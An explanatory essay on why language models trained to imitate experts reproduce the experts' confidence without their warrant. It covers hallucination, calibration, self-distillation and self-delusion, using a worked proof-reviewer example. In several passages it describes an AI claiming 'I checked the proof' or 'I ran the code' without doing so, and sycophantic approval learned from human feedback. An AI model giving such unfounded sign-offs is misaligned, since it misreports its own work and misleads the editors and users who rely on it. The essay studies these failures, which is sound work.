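# When an AI imitates an expert's confidence without the knowledge behind it

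## What does an expert's assurance rest on, and what does an imitator copy?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text that people have written. Some of those people were experts reporting what they had found, and a model can learn their way of reporting, including their confidence, without investigating anything itself. For example, a researcher might work through a colleague's manuscript line by line and then write, "I checked the proof; it is sound." A model trained on her past reviews could write the same sentence about another manuscript without checking the proof. A reader who sees only the two sentences cannot tell which one was based on a reading of the proof.

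Her sentence states that the proof is sound. It also expresses more confidence than if she had written that the proof "looks fine" or "is probably right". That degree of confidence is the sentence's *assurance*. Her *warrant* is whatever entitles her to make the statement, which may be evidence, competence or a particular *check*, the examination that settled the matter for her. Here the check was the line-by-line reading.

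People can also express more or less assurance than they have warrant for. A tired reviewer may skim forty pages and approve the proof, while a timid one verifies every lemma and writes "seems OK to me". Warrant doesn't guarantee truth either, since the careful reviewer may have missed an error and the skimmed proof may be sound. "I checked the proof" is also a claim about what the speaker did. A model that writes this and calls the proof correct without checking it could be right about the proof by luck, but its claim to have checked would still be false.

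### What the written record leaves out

A transcript of the researcher's reviews preserves her statements and their tone, but seldom the reading that came before them. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, describe text on the web as the compressed result of a much longer human thought process, most of which is never written down. They give the example of a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". A model that learns from the remark alone misses the thinking behind it, which included Hinton's knowledge of how developers had trained GPT-4 on a vast body of human writing and his comparison with the way a caterpillar turns what it has eaten into something new.

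The loss is measurable. Ruan and colleagues had the commercial model GPT-4o-mini write out the missing background and reasoning behind passages of mathematical web text, then continued training a small model on the expanded passages. The small model then solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a standard test of mathematical problem-solving. It solved 5.7% when trained on the raw text instead, and 19.4% when trained on step-by-step paraphrases of that text.

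So a model can put back some of what authors leave out. But GPT-4o-mini composed reasoning that would fit, rather than recovering what the original authors had thought. For a derivation, that may work just as well, since anyone can check the steps. It doesn't help with a sentence such as "I ran the code and it passed", which is justified only if the writer ran the code and it passed, however plausible the account.

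Proof-checking lies between these cases. The whole proof is on the page, so a model with enough mathematical ability could follow it, find no gap, and have its own grounds for assurance, while a weaker model could not. *Hidden information* is what the expert knew when speaking and the imitator can neither see nor work out, so whether the result of a check is hidden depends partly on the imitator's ability.

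### How developers make an imitator

An *imitator* is a model trained or prompted to produce what a particular person or kind of expert would say. The simplest method is *behavior cloning*. Developers record what an expert did in various situations, then adjust the model to make those recorded outputs as probable as possible. A self-driving car learns to predict the expert's steering from the view of the road, and a language model learns to predict what the expert wrote next from the text so far.

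*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), a textbook, states that learning from an expert's demonstrations depends on assuming that the expert acts optimally and that the right action for a situation can be inferred from the recorded demonstrations. The second part of this assumption fails wherever the expert acted on something that the record does not contain.

Imitation learning, the family of methods that includes behavior cloning, has become the dominant framework for understanding how language models learn, according to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In *pre-training*, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue, which amounts to cloning a great many authors at once. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post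 from the AI company Anthropic, argues that a model learns to simulate people in order to predict this text well. For instance, it needs some model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches accurately.

Developers can then narrow the imitation by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Often that text consists of requests paired with answers that people wrote, as *What is behavioral cloning?* explains, so the model learns to follow instructions by copying people who followed them. The text can also come from a single person. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on one individual's conversation, with added markers for the timing and rhythm of speech. The model was trained to generate that person's replies to questions, with the aim of reproducing their conversational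 style.

*Prompting* requires no further training. A user gives the model some text, such as an instruction to answer as a referee for a mathematics journal or samples of a particular referee's reports, and the model continues from there. Marks and colleagues call this conditioning, in the statistical sense, because the model predicts text exactly as before but the added text changes which continuations are probable. Developers could make a rudimentary assistant this way by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request.

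Imitations of this kind can be very close. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) reports that language models with access to a database of each member's tweets produced new ones largely indistinguishable from real ones. This finding is about resemblance, and a generated tweet announcing how a member will vote could read exactly like her own even if she has not yet decided.

This problem came to public notice in March 2026 through Grammarly, a writing aid that had offered an "expert review" feature. The feature commented on a user's draft in ways "inspired by" named authors and scholars, among them Stephen King and Steven Pinker. According to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026), the company does not appear to have asked any of them. A blog post, *grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars* (2026), describes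 a test its author ran with Kishonna Gray, a visiting scholar. They had Grammarly generate a thousand-word essay on black game studies and then asked for the expert review, and Gray's name came up among the experts. Her name gave the comments an assurance that only her own reading of the essay could have justified.

Grammarly's parent company announced on March 11 that it was disabling the feature, and the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action the same day. The company said the suggestions drew on published work and did not claim that the experts had taken part. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that this was "just garbage", and that Grammarly was using scholars' names to make the feedback feel more credible. Kaag has a stake in this, since he made a chatbot for another company, Rebind, but his comparison is still useful.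 He recorded thirty hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden*, which the Rebind system quotes verbatim, with attribution. A reader who gets one of Kaag's remarks from that chatbot is getting a view he formed after reading the book, whereas the Grammarly feature attached experts' names to comments on drafts they had never seen.

### Why today's assistants are not pure imitators

After pre-training, current assistants also go through *reinforcement learning*. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can reflect approval, such as which of two replies human raters prefer, or an outcome, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or code passes its tests. In both cases, the model learns from scores on its own answers rather than simply copying what an expert once wrote.

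Training a model with rewards for correct outcomes can build real competence, which helps justify the model's assurance. Rewarding human approval is a less reliable way to build competence. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that training on human feedback also induces *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user, and that this is most dangerous when a researcher wants criticism. A model with this tendency would pass too many proofs as a reviewer, and its copying of experts would not fully explain the error.

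A model can also learn skills by imitation. Marks and colleagues point out that it cannot reliably predict the worked solution to 347 × 28 unless it has learned how to multiply. They also hold that later training mostly refines a character the model already learned to simulate in pre-training, though they say they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are roughly right, the finished assistant will keep habits of speech that came from human experts, along with whatever skill it has acquired. That skill may well be enough to check the next proof, but "I checked the proof" is true only if the assistant has actually checked it.

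### Hallucination, calibration and abstention

A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They also note a common rival definition, on which a hallucination is any output without grounding in the training data or the prompt. A model that names a date at random will be right about one time in 365. When it is right, it has made a true statement with full assurance but no warrant, which is a hallucination only under the rival definition. Falsehood is much easier to score than lack of grounding, so a count of hallucinations will usually leave out these lucky guesses, which belong to the wider category of unwarranted assurance.

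*Calibration* is agreement between how confident someone says they are and how often they turn out to be right. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster. If she is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, not of any single one. A forecaster who looked up the yearly average chance of rain and repeated it every morning would be calibrated over the year without ever checking the day's weather.

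*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this ability, also counts replies that express uncertainty or ask for clarification instead of giving a definite answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. None of them abstained, and they confidently gave three unrelated expansions, all wrong. A reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for the context.

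How often a model abstains can matter more to its users than how much it knows. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

Judging by the first column, the two models had about the same amount of knowledge. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on roughly 46% of the questions it answered, while o4-mini was right on only 24%. A person who received an answer from o4-mini therefore had much less reason to trust it.

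### The proof-checker as a test case

Interest in these distinctions comes partly from *alignment research*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Some proposals would speed up that work with imitations of researchers whom the field already trusts. Others would then rely on the imitations' approval. Imitation appeals to people who worry about what a powerful AI system might pursue, because the system is trained to be indistinguishable from a human, which seems a safer target than most. But a *sign-off*, a statement that work has been examined and may be relied on, is valuable only because of the examination. A model can become indistinguishable from a researcher on paper by producing sign-offs as often as she does and in her tone, without examining the work. Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether such a sign-off could ever give its reader knowledge, as a trusted colleague's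 word can.

A case with fixed numbers makes the difference between the researcher and her imitator easier to examine. Suppose that authors send her proofs and that 70% of the proofs they send are sound. Her check has these properties:

- it passes every sound proof;
- it catches 95% of the flawed ones and lets the other 5% through.

She writes "I checked the proof; it is sound" when, and only when, a proof passes her check. Her assurance is therefore reliable but not infallible, as an expert's usually is. The imitator has learned from her past reviews and can read the new manuscript, but it does not have the result of her check and is not yet good enough at mathematics to work it out.

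## Why does copying an expert who knows more produce unfounded confidence?

When the imitator writes a verdict on a new manuscript, it is in effect guessing the result of a check it cannot see, but it writes as confidently as the researcher does when she knows the result. It can then mistake its own verdict for evidence about the proof, because in its training data such verdicts came from someone who had read the proof. Training on more of her reviews would not solve either problem, because even the best possible predictor of her reviews would still have both if it didn't know the results of her checks.

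### Guessing the result of the check

Let *x* stand for what the researcher writes and *h* for the hidden information, which here is whether the proof passed her check. The imitator does not have *h*, so its best prediction of her words is an average over the results she might have got:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

P(h) is the probability of each result, and P(x | h) is the probability that she writes x after getting it. Out of 1,000 proofs, 700 are sound and all of those pass. Of the 300 flawed ones, 5% get through, which adds another 15. A proof therefore passes with probability 0.715. Since she writes "sound" after every pass and never otherwise,

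P("sound") = 1 × 0.715 + 0 × 0.285 = 0.715

Behavior cloning pushes the imitator towards this probability because that value makes her recorded reviews most likely. The model then writes a review by sampling from the distribution it has learned. Drawing x from P(x) gives the same results as first drawing h from P(h) and then writing what she would write if she had observed that value. The model need not go through those two stages internally, but its reviews would be just like those of someone who spun a wheel to decide whether the proof had passed and then reported the outcome as if it came from a careful reading.

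An honest colleague who had no time to read the manuscript might write, "I haven't verified this, but about 70% of the proofs we get are sound." The imitator has no reason to write that, because the researcher never did. Its uncertainty shows only in how its reviews vary, since it writes "sound" in some and "flawed" in others, with full confidence each time.

The table compares the researcher with an imitator that can never do her check, and with a better one that can do it for half of the proofs but has to guess on the rest.

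| Reviewer | Writes "sound" | Is right when it writes "sound" | Share of flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 71.5% | 97.9% | 5% |
| Imitator that cannot check | 71.5% | 70% | 71.5% |
| Imitator that can check half | 71.5% | about 84% | about 38% |

When the imitator that cannot check calls a proof sound, it is right 70% of the time, because its verdict doesn't depend on the proof and 70% of proofs are sound. Its rejections are even less reliable, since 70% of the proofs it rejects are sound, whereas the researcher rejects only flawed proofs.

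The first column is the same for all three, so an editor could not find the fault by comparing the reviewers' approval rates or wording. The editor would have to establish independently which proofs are sound and compare the verdicts with that.

Unequal reasoning ability has the same effect as unequal information. A model that cannot follow a proof can predict the verdict no better than if it had never seen the manuscript. It will also learn checking habits that do not suit its own ability. If the researcher is quick at algebra and rarely checks her calculations on a computer, the imitator will learn to check just as rarely, even if it makes algebra mistakes that she would not. An imitator that was better at algebra than the researcher would copy checks it did not need, which wastes effort but is usually less dangerous.

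### How imitation loses the cautious option

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *imitation gap* for the difference between a teacher's behavior and what a student with less information learns by copying it. The paper proves that a student trained perfectly to copy the teacher learns the average of the teacher's behavior over all the situations that look alike to the student. This is the sum above, applied to actions instead of words.

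The "poisoned doors" example shows how much an agent can lose through this averaging. An agent faces a row of doors. The first has a lock with a fixed code, and opening it gives a reward of 1. The others are unlocked. One of them, chosen anew each round, gives 2, and each of the rest gives −2. An agent that doesn't know which unlocked door is good should work out the code by trial and error, then open the first door every time. The expert knows which door is good, so it goes straight there and never tries the lock.

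The imitator learns from this to open an unlocked door at random. With N doors, its average return is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1). With ten doors, it loses about 1.56 per round on average, when it could have had a guaranteed gain of 1. It does worse than an agent that ignored the expert and practiced on the lock.

For the proof-checker, the locked door corresponds to writing "I could not verify this". That is often the best thing a reviewer can write without the result of the check, but the researcher never demonstrates it because she always has the result. Later training may not fix this. Weihs and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning would have to undo the agent's habit and then wait for the agent to enter the whole code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. The obstacle should be smaller for a language model, which can write "I could not verify this" far more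 easily than an agent can guess a long code. But training can only reward admissions of ignorance if the model sometimes makes them.

One proposed remedy is to have the student imitate the teacher only where the student can predict the teacher's action from what it sees, and to train it by reward everywhere else.

### Students of a teacher who has the answer

Developers of language models now deliberately train models to copy a teacher that has more information. In *self-distillation*, the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes extra material, such as a worked solution, while the student's prompt contains only the question. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Since the two are otherwise identical, any difference between their predictions comes from the extra material.

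That difference can be large. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a small model continued from attempts that had gone wrong. It reached the correct answer in 77% of cases with the reference solution in its prompt and in 37% without it. With an unrelated solution, it did so in 32%, so the improvement came from the reference solution's content rather than the longer prompt.

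The extra material also changes how the teacher writes. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model used ten words that tend to mark doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check", when solving 100 mathematics problems. The model used them an average of 182.5 times per solution when it worked unaided and 8.8 times when it was shown the full solution. Its answers were about a seventh as long when it had the solution, which explains part of the drop, but the rate per word still fell by roughly two thirds.

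Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on either 800 of its correct unaided solutions or 800 correct guided ones. Before this training, it scored 54.8% on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. It scored 51.0% after training on the unaided solutions and 20.2% after training on the guided ones. All the solutions were correct, so wrong answers in the training data cannot explain the drop. They attribute it to the model learning a way of writing that only works for someone who already has the solution, and losing the habit of stopping to doubt a step. The guided solutions were also much shorter, so the missing doubt may not be the only cause. Still, copying an expert's confidence evidently can make a model worse at solving problems, as well as make it sound more capable than it is.

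It is less clear whether such training makes a model more overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the student picks up the teacher's certainty without its evidence. The models in the study stated a numerical confidence with each answer, and self-distillation raised the average in all eight comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, one method raised it from 89.7% to 97.2%. But accuracy also rose, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 58.7 points to 48.1. The paper's text describes the overconfidence as getting worse, but its figures show the gap shrinking in all eight comparisons.

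A different result from the same experiments supports their argument better. When Qwen3-8B answered questions about using software tools, the chance that a correct answer came with a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 39.6% to 8.5%. By then the model's average stated confidence was 99.6%, which gave readers almost no help in judging which answers to trust. The other combinations of model and task gave mixed results on this measure. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that kept the teacher's reasoning but replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts. This version stated an average confidence of 69.9% and was right 70.6% of the time, which suggests that the near-certainty came largely from copying a teacher who could see the answer.

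*Overcoming Scaling Limits* predicts that copying a better-informed teacher can make a student more uncertain. The student can still write confidently, because the predicted uncertainty is in the probabilities from which it draws its words. If it gives 71.5% to "sound" and 28.5% to "flawed", it is quite uncertain about which word comes next, but the reader gets a confident verdict whichever word it draws.

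### When the model treats its own words as evidence

Language models write a piece at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how this can lead to what they call *self-delusion*, in which a model's own output counts as evidence about facts it never observed.

A problem called "prize-or-frog" illustrates this. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

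The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It still gives each box one half, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In the records, opening box 1 is always followed by a prize, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. The correct probability is one half, since a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

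The error lies in *conditioning* on the choice, which means treating it as an observation and inferring what probably led to it. That is right for the expert's choices, because the position of the prize caused them. It is wrong for the model's own choice, which had a different cause. For that case statisticians use *intervention*, written with the *do-operator* as do(a), which treats an action as set from outside and draws no conclusion about its usual causes. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but if somebody pushes the needle down by hand, the weather forecast should stay the same. With θ for the position of the prize and a for the box chosen, the two calculations are:

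P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½

Conditioning and intervening differ only in the last factor, the probability of each position. Conditioning updates this probability based on the choice, while intervening leaves it at one half.

The same thing happens with the proof. In the researcher's reviews, "I checked the proof; it is sound" precedes a proof that really is sound 97.9% of the time. Suppose that the imitator has just written this sentence without doing the check. If it conditions on the sentence, it will go on as though the proof were almost certainly sound:

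P(sound | "sound") = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.05) ≈ 0.979

P(sound | do("sound")) = 0.70

An editor who asked this imitator for the probability that the proof is sound would get 70% before its favorable verdict and about 98% after it. The correct figure is still 70%, because the imitator's verdict adds nothing to what was known about the proof. The unfounded confidence would carry over into whatever the model wrote next, such as a summary for the journal or a reply to somebody who doubts one of the lemmas. If the imitator had written "flawed" instead, it would go on as though the proof were certainly wrong, since the researcher's rejections are always correct.

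Treating the sentence as an intervention would correct this second error but not the first. In prize-or-frog, a model that treats its choice this way still picks a box at random, but it no longer predicts that it will find the prize.

When a task offers repeated feedback, though, the correction can also improve the model's choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambler with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model was imitating an expert who usually played the best machine. In one run where it conditioned on its own past choices, it played machine 3 in nineteen of twenty rounds, although that machine paid only five times. It had treated its early choices as if the expert had made them, and so as evidence that machine 3 was the best. The model settled on the best machine in all three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, but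 in only one of the three where it conditioned on them. These runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to show how often it occurs.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and always makes a profit by buying or selling accordingly. In a record of her trades that leaves out what she knew, both buying and selling lead to profit. A model trained on this record will trade at random and predict a profit every time. They also describe how a chatbot could make a similar mistake when asked who wrote a research paper. It guesses "Maxwell", and the rest of its text treats Maxwell's authorship as established. Other evidence is needed to determine how much language-model hallucination arises this way.

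Douglas and colleagues tested the mechanism on a small model playing a padlock game. The player has to set fifteen switches to a secret code. Ten of them have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change each time. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try. It could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five, and it then predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts. The researchers measured how far these predictions were from the true chances and got 1.39, where zero means no error.

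They stress that a larger model or more games of the same kind would not fix this, because it is not a failure to learn the training data. But their tests used toy games and small models, and they leave full-scale language models for future work.

### Making the expert and the imitator equally informed

The most direct remedy is to give the imitator what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues show that when the model can see where the prize is before choosing, it picks the right box, and conditioning then gives the same answer as intervening. For the proof-checker, developers could attach the researcher's marked-up copy of the manuscript to each review in the training data, and give the model an equivalent record of a real check when it writes a new review.

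In practice, it is hard to list everything an expert relied on. The researcher may have recognized a lemma from a seminar years ago, or known that one of the authors tends to be careless with limits. If the developers leave something out, they get no warning, because the model fills the gap with a guess and its reviews look the same as before.

Extra context can even hurt performance if it consists of the model's own past actions. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found that cloned controllers in several simulated tasks performed worse when they could see the history of the task. The paper uses the term *latching* for the resulting behavior, where the model keeps repeating its earlier actions. In a version of the slot-machine problem, some cloned players chose one of five machines at random and stayed with it for 2,000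 rounds, despite feedback that it was the wrong one.

The opposite approach is to take information away from the expert. If the researcher couldn't do her check before writing reviews, she would write things like "probably fine, but I haven't verified it". A model that copied those reviews would express a level of confidence that its own knowledge justified.

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, tried something similar with a robot arm that had to fit pegs into matching holes. People demonstrated the task by operating the arm remotely while watching through its cameras. In one condition they saw everything, while in the other, software masked the shape of the hole, so they had to feel their way in. The training recordings were unmasked in both conditions, so only the demonstrators' behavior differed.

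After training on square and star-shaped pegs, the robot had to insert two shapes it had never seen:

| What the demonstrators saw | Success with plus-shaped peg | Success with elliptical peg |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate random noise over the image | 96% | 79% |
| Heavy random noise over the image | 21% | 54% |
| Shape of the hole masked | 100% | 96% |

Demonstrators who could see the hole went straight to it, so the robot that copied them learned little it could use when the shape was new. Those who could not see the hole had to search for it, and searching also worked for other shapes. Heavy noise made the demonstrations themselves worse, with the human operators succeeding only 58% of the time. Zisselman and colleagues say that each task may need its own way of hiding information from the demonstrator, and that how much to hide is an open question.

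This experiment measured success on new tasks, not calibration. It does show that a demonstrator with less information displays behavior useful to a learner facing something unfamiliar, which the poisoned-doors expert did not. A proof-checker trained on blindfolded reviews would learn to express appropriate doubt, but those reviews would contain none of the verdicts that made the researcher's reviews worth having.

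Several methods for language models offer a compromise. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes one that gives the teacher a list of criteria for a good answer instead of the answer itself, which leaves several lines of reasoning open. Another compares teacher and student word by word and ignores the teacher wherever they disagree too strongly, because such disagreement suggests that the teacher is relying on information the student doesn't have.

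### Correcting the imitator's own attempts

Both remedies above change what goes into the demonstrations. Ortega and colleagues instead propose letting the imitator choose an action, after which the expert reveals what she would have done and the task continues from the imitator's choice. The imitator then learns from histories that contain its own mistakes. With the proof-checker, the researcher would step in after the imitator had written "I checked the proof; it is sound". In 28.5% of cases her own check would have found a gap, and she would write that the proof has one. The imitator would learn that its own approvals, unlike hers, are often followed by a correction.

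This requires the expert to be available during training. Developers who have only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations cannot find out what she would have said about a mistake she never made. Ortega and colleagues described imitation from such recordings as an open problem when the recordings depend on unknown hidden information.

An expert who knows more than the student can also give corrections that convey this knowledge in a form the student cannot use. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) trained a language model to do household tasks in a text-based game, with corrections from a second model that could see where every object was. They varied how freely this teacher used what it could see. After training, the student completed 73.1% of tasks when the teacher had used very little of this information, 91% when it had used a moderate amount, and 5.2% when it had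 revealed the hidden facts openly.

The difference came from the kind of reason the student learned to give. A moderate teacher that could see a phone on a desk would advise searching the desks first because phones are often found there, and the student could use that reason in another house. A teacher that simply announced where the object was taught the student to announce locations it had no way of knowing. In a review, "look first at the lemmas where the authors exchange two limits" would be useful for other manuscripts too, while "Lemma 4 is wrong" would help only with that one.

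A student may learn nothing from copying a perfect teacher if the teacher relies on information the student doesn't have. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a simple game in which a student writes a string of zeros and ones and wins only if all the digits are the same. The student starts by choosing each digit at random, so with ten digits it wins about once in 500 tries. The teacher looks ahead at the last digit of the student's attempt and recommends that digit at every position. A player who followed this rule would always win. But at each position the student has seen only the earlier digits, which give no clue to the last one, so to the student the recommendation is equally likely to be zero or one. The best it can do to imitate the teacher is to keep choosing digits at random, so training changes nothing.

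Developers can also retrain the model on its own outputs instead of an expert's. Ortega and colleagues warn that putting a model's text back into its training data will only confirm its delusions. Douglas and colleagues, however, found that retraining nearly removed the delusion in the padlock game, reducing their measure of it from 1.39 to 0.18. The crucial difference is that they labeled each failed attempt to find the code as a failure before training on it. If a reviewer model's approvals went back into its training data without labels showing which proofs were sound, they would look like more cases of a researcher approving a proof.

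However, retraining only raised the padlock model's success rate at opening padlocks from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had stopped predicting success after a guess, but it still had to guess the last five switches. A proof-checker retrained the same way would correctly give a 70% chance that a proof it had just approved was sound, but it still could not identify the flawed proofs.

Retraining can also help with the opposite error, in which a model plays too cautiously because it chooses moves as if its later play will be as poor as that of the average player in its training data. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on every possible game of tic-tac-toe, then had it generate moves typical of games that its side won. Moving first against a random opponent, it scored 0.71, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it scored 0.83.

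What developers reward during retraining also matters. Suppose they allow the imitator that cannot check proofs to answer only "sound" or "flawed", and reward it for each correct verdict. It gets 58.6% of verdicts right by copying the researcher's frequencies, but would get 70% right by always writing "sound". Rewarding correct verdicts would therefore train it to approve every proof, including the flawed ones.

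### When a strong model can recover what the expert knew

If a model can work out the expert's hidden information from what it observes, its confidence is as well founded as the expert's, because only one possibility is left to average over. Ortega and colleagues say that self-delusion may be a minor problem in many domains, because the observations there are rich enough to determine what the expert was responding to.

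The objection is strong for proof-checking, where the model can read the whole proof, and it gets stronger as models improve at mathematics. Imitation training even rewards looking for gaps, since a model that can tell whether a proof is sound will predict the expert's verdicts better than one that relies only on how often she approves. The imitator in the example could therefore go from checking half of the proofs to checking nearly all of them.

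Sometimes the missing information comes out later. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner can eventually match a better-informed expert if events during the task reveal the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. The learner also has to train on the consequences of its own actions, or on an expert's responses to them. Pure cloning matched the expert only for some settings of the slot-machine problem, and a slight change in how noisy the feedback was could make it fail completely. A reviewer model could meet both conditions if it exchanged several drafts with the authors before anyone relied on its verdict, but a single sign-off that leads straight to publication meets neither.

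Even a strong model can't determine facts that don't affect anything it can see, such as whether the researcher ran her code. It might predict well what the code would output by reading it, and with access to a computer it could run the code itself. It would then have its own grounds for confidence, which is better than recovering hers.

An imitator with partial ability is also harder to spot than one with none. If it can check 90% of the proofs and guesses on the rest, it is right about 95% of the time when it calls a proof "sound", close to the researcher's 97.9%. But it passes nearly 12% of the flawed proofs, more than twice the share she passes, and it approves the proofs it guessed on in the same words as the ones it checked.

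## How much of language-model hallucination comes from imitation?

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that developers can teach a language model to hallucinate by fine-tuning it on correct answers that it doesn't already know. According to the technology site The Decoder, he compared what a model learns in pre-training to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure that reads answers off the graph. If the fine-tuning data gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, and the model already has this fact, it learns to report what it knows. But if the data also gives "Solo" as the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and that fact is not in the graph, the model learns to give a plausible title without knowing whether it is right.

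Schulman also warned of the opposite error, in which a model learns to withhold information. A demonstrator could cause this by writing "I don't know" in reply to a question that the model could have answered. Demonstrators can't easily avoid either error, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument in more detail. He limited it to questions that a model has to answer from memory, which excludes tasks such as summarizing a text or writing a story. Fine-tuning a model on an answer it doesn't know may make it memorize that one answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may teach the model more generally to make answers up. Goldberg concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, because it can give invented answers low scores.

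He applied the same reasoning to developers who train a small public model on ChatGPT's answers. The two models have learned different facts, so when ChatGPT's answers rely on facts the small one lacks, the small one learns to invent answers. It may also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT declined them.

Readers raised two objections in the comments on Goldberg's post. One was that fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, so the model might learn that the film is called *Solo*. The other was that OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had reported fewer hallucinations after fine-tuning on demonstrations than before fine-tuning or after reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning appeared only in the largest model. Neither side had an experiment that varied what the model knew.

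### Unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that when a model cannot answer some of its training questions, it can still improve its predictions by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. Its best strategy is a "blind guess" based on all of those answers together, much as the imitator in the proof-checking example averages over the results it cannot see. They expected the model to make the same guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

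Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small public model, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model had done badly on it before fine-tuning. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, they were all B or C. Both fine-tuned models tended to choose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses spread over all four letters, while the second's moved towards an even split between B and C.

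A second test used trivia questions with short written answers. A model trained on the correct answers gave wrong answers more often as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with the unfamiliar examples relabeled "I don't know", increasingly gave that reply instead. A third model was trained with the same proportion of "I don't know" labels, but they weren't linked to unfamiliarity, and its replies did not vary with how familiar the question was.

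This result is good evidence for Schulman's mechanism. When the proof-checking imitator can't follow proofs, it falls back on the researcher's usual mix of verdicts. If the developers had relabeled her reviews of those proofs as "I could not verify this", it would probably give that response instead. But the experiment is less informative about how much hallucination fine-tuning causes. A model that has never learned a fact would probably get it wrong before fine-tuning too, if a user could get it to answer at all.

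### Damage to facts the model already had

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, instead studied how learning new facts affects the facts a model already knows. They first tested what Google's model PaLM 2-S knew by asking it each question 170 times, with different sample questions in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they counted the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of questions with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

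The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training when performance peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and their presence did almost no harm. After fifty passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple equation fitted the results well:

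accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

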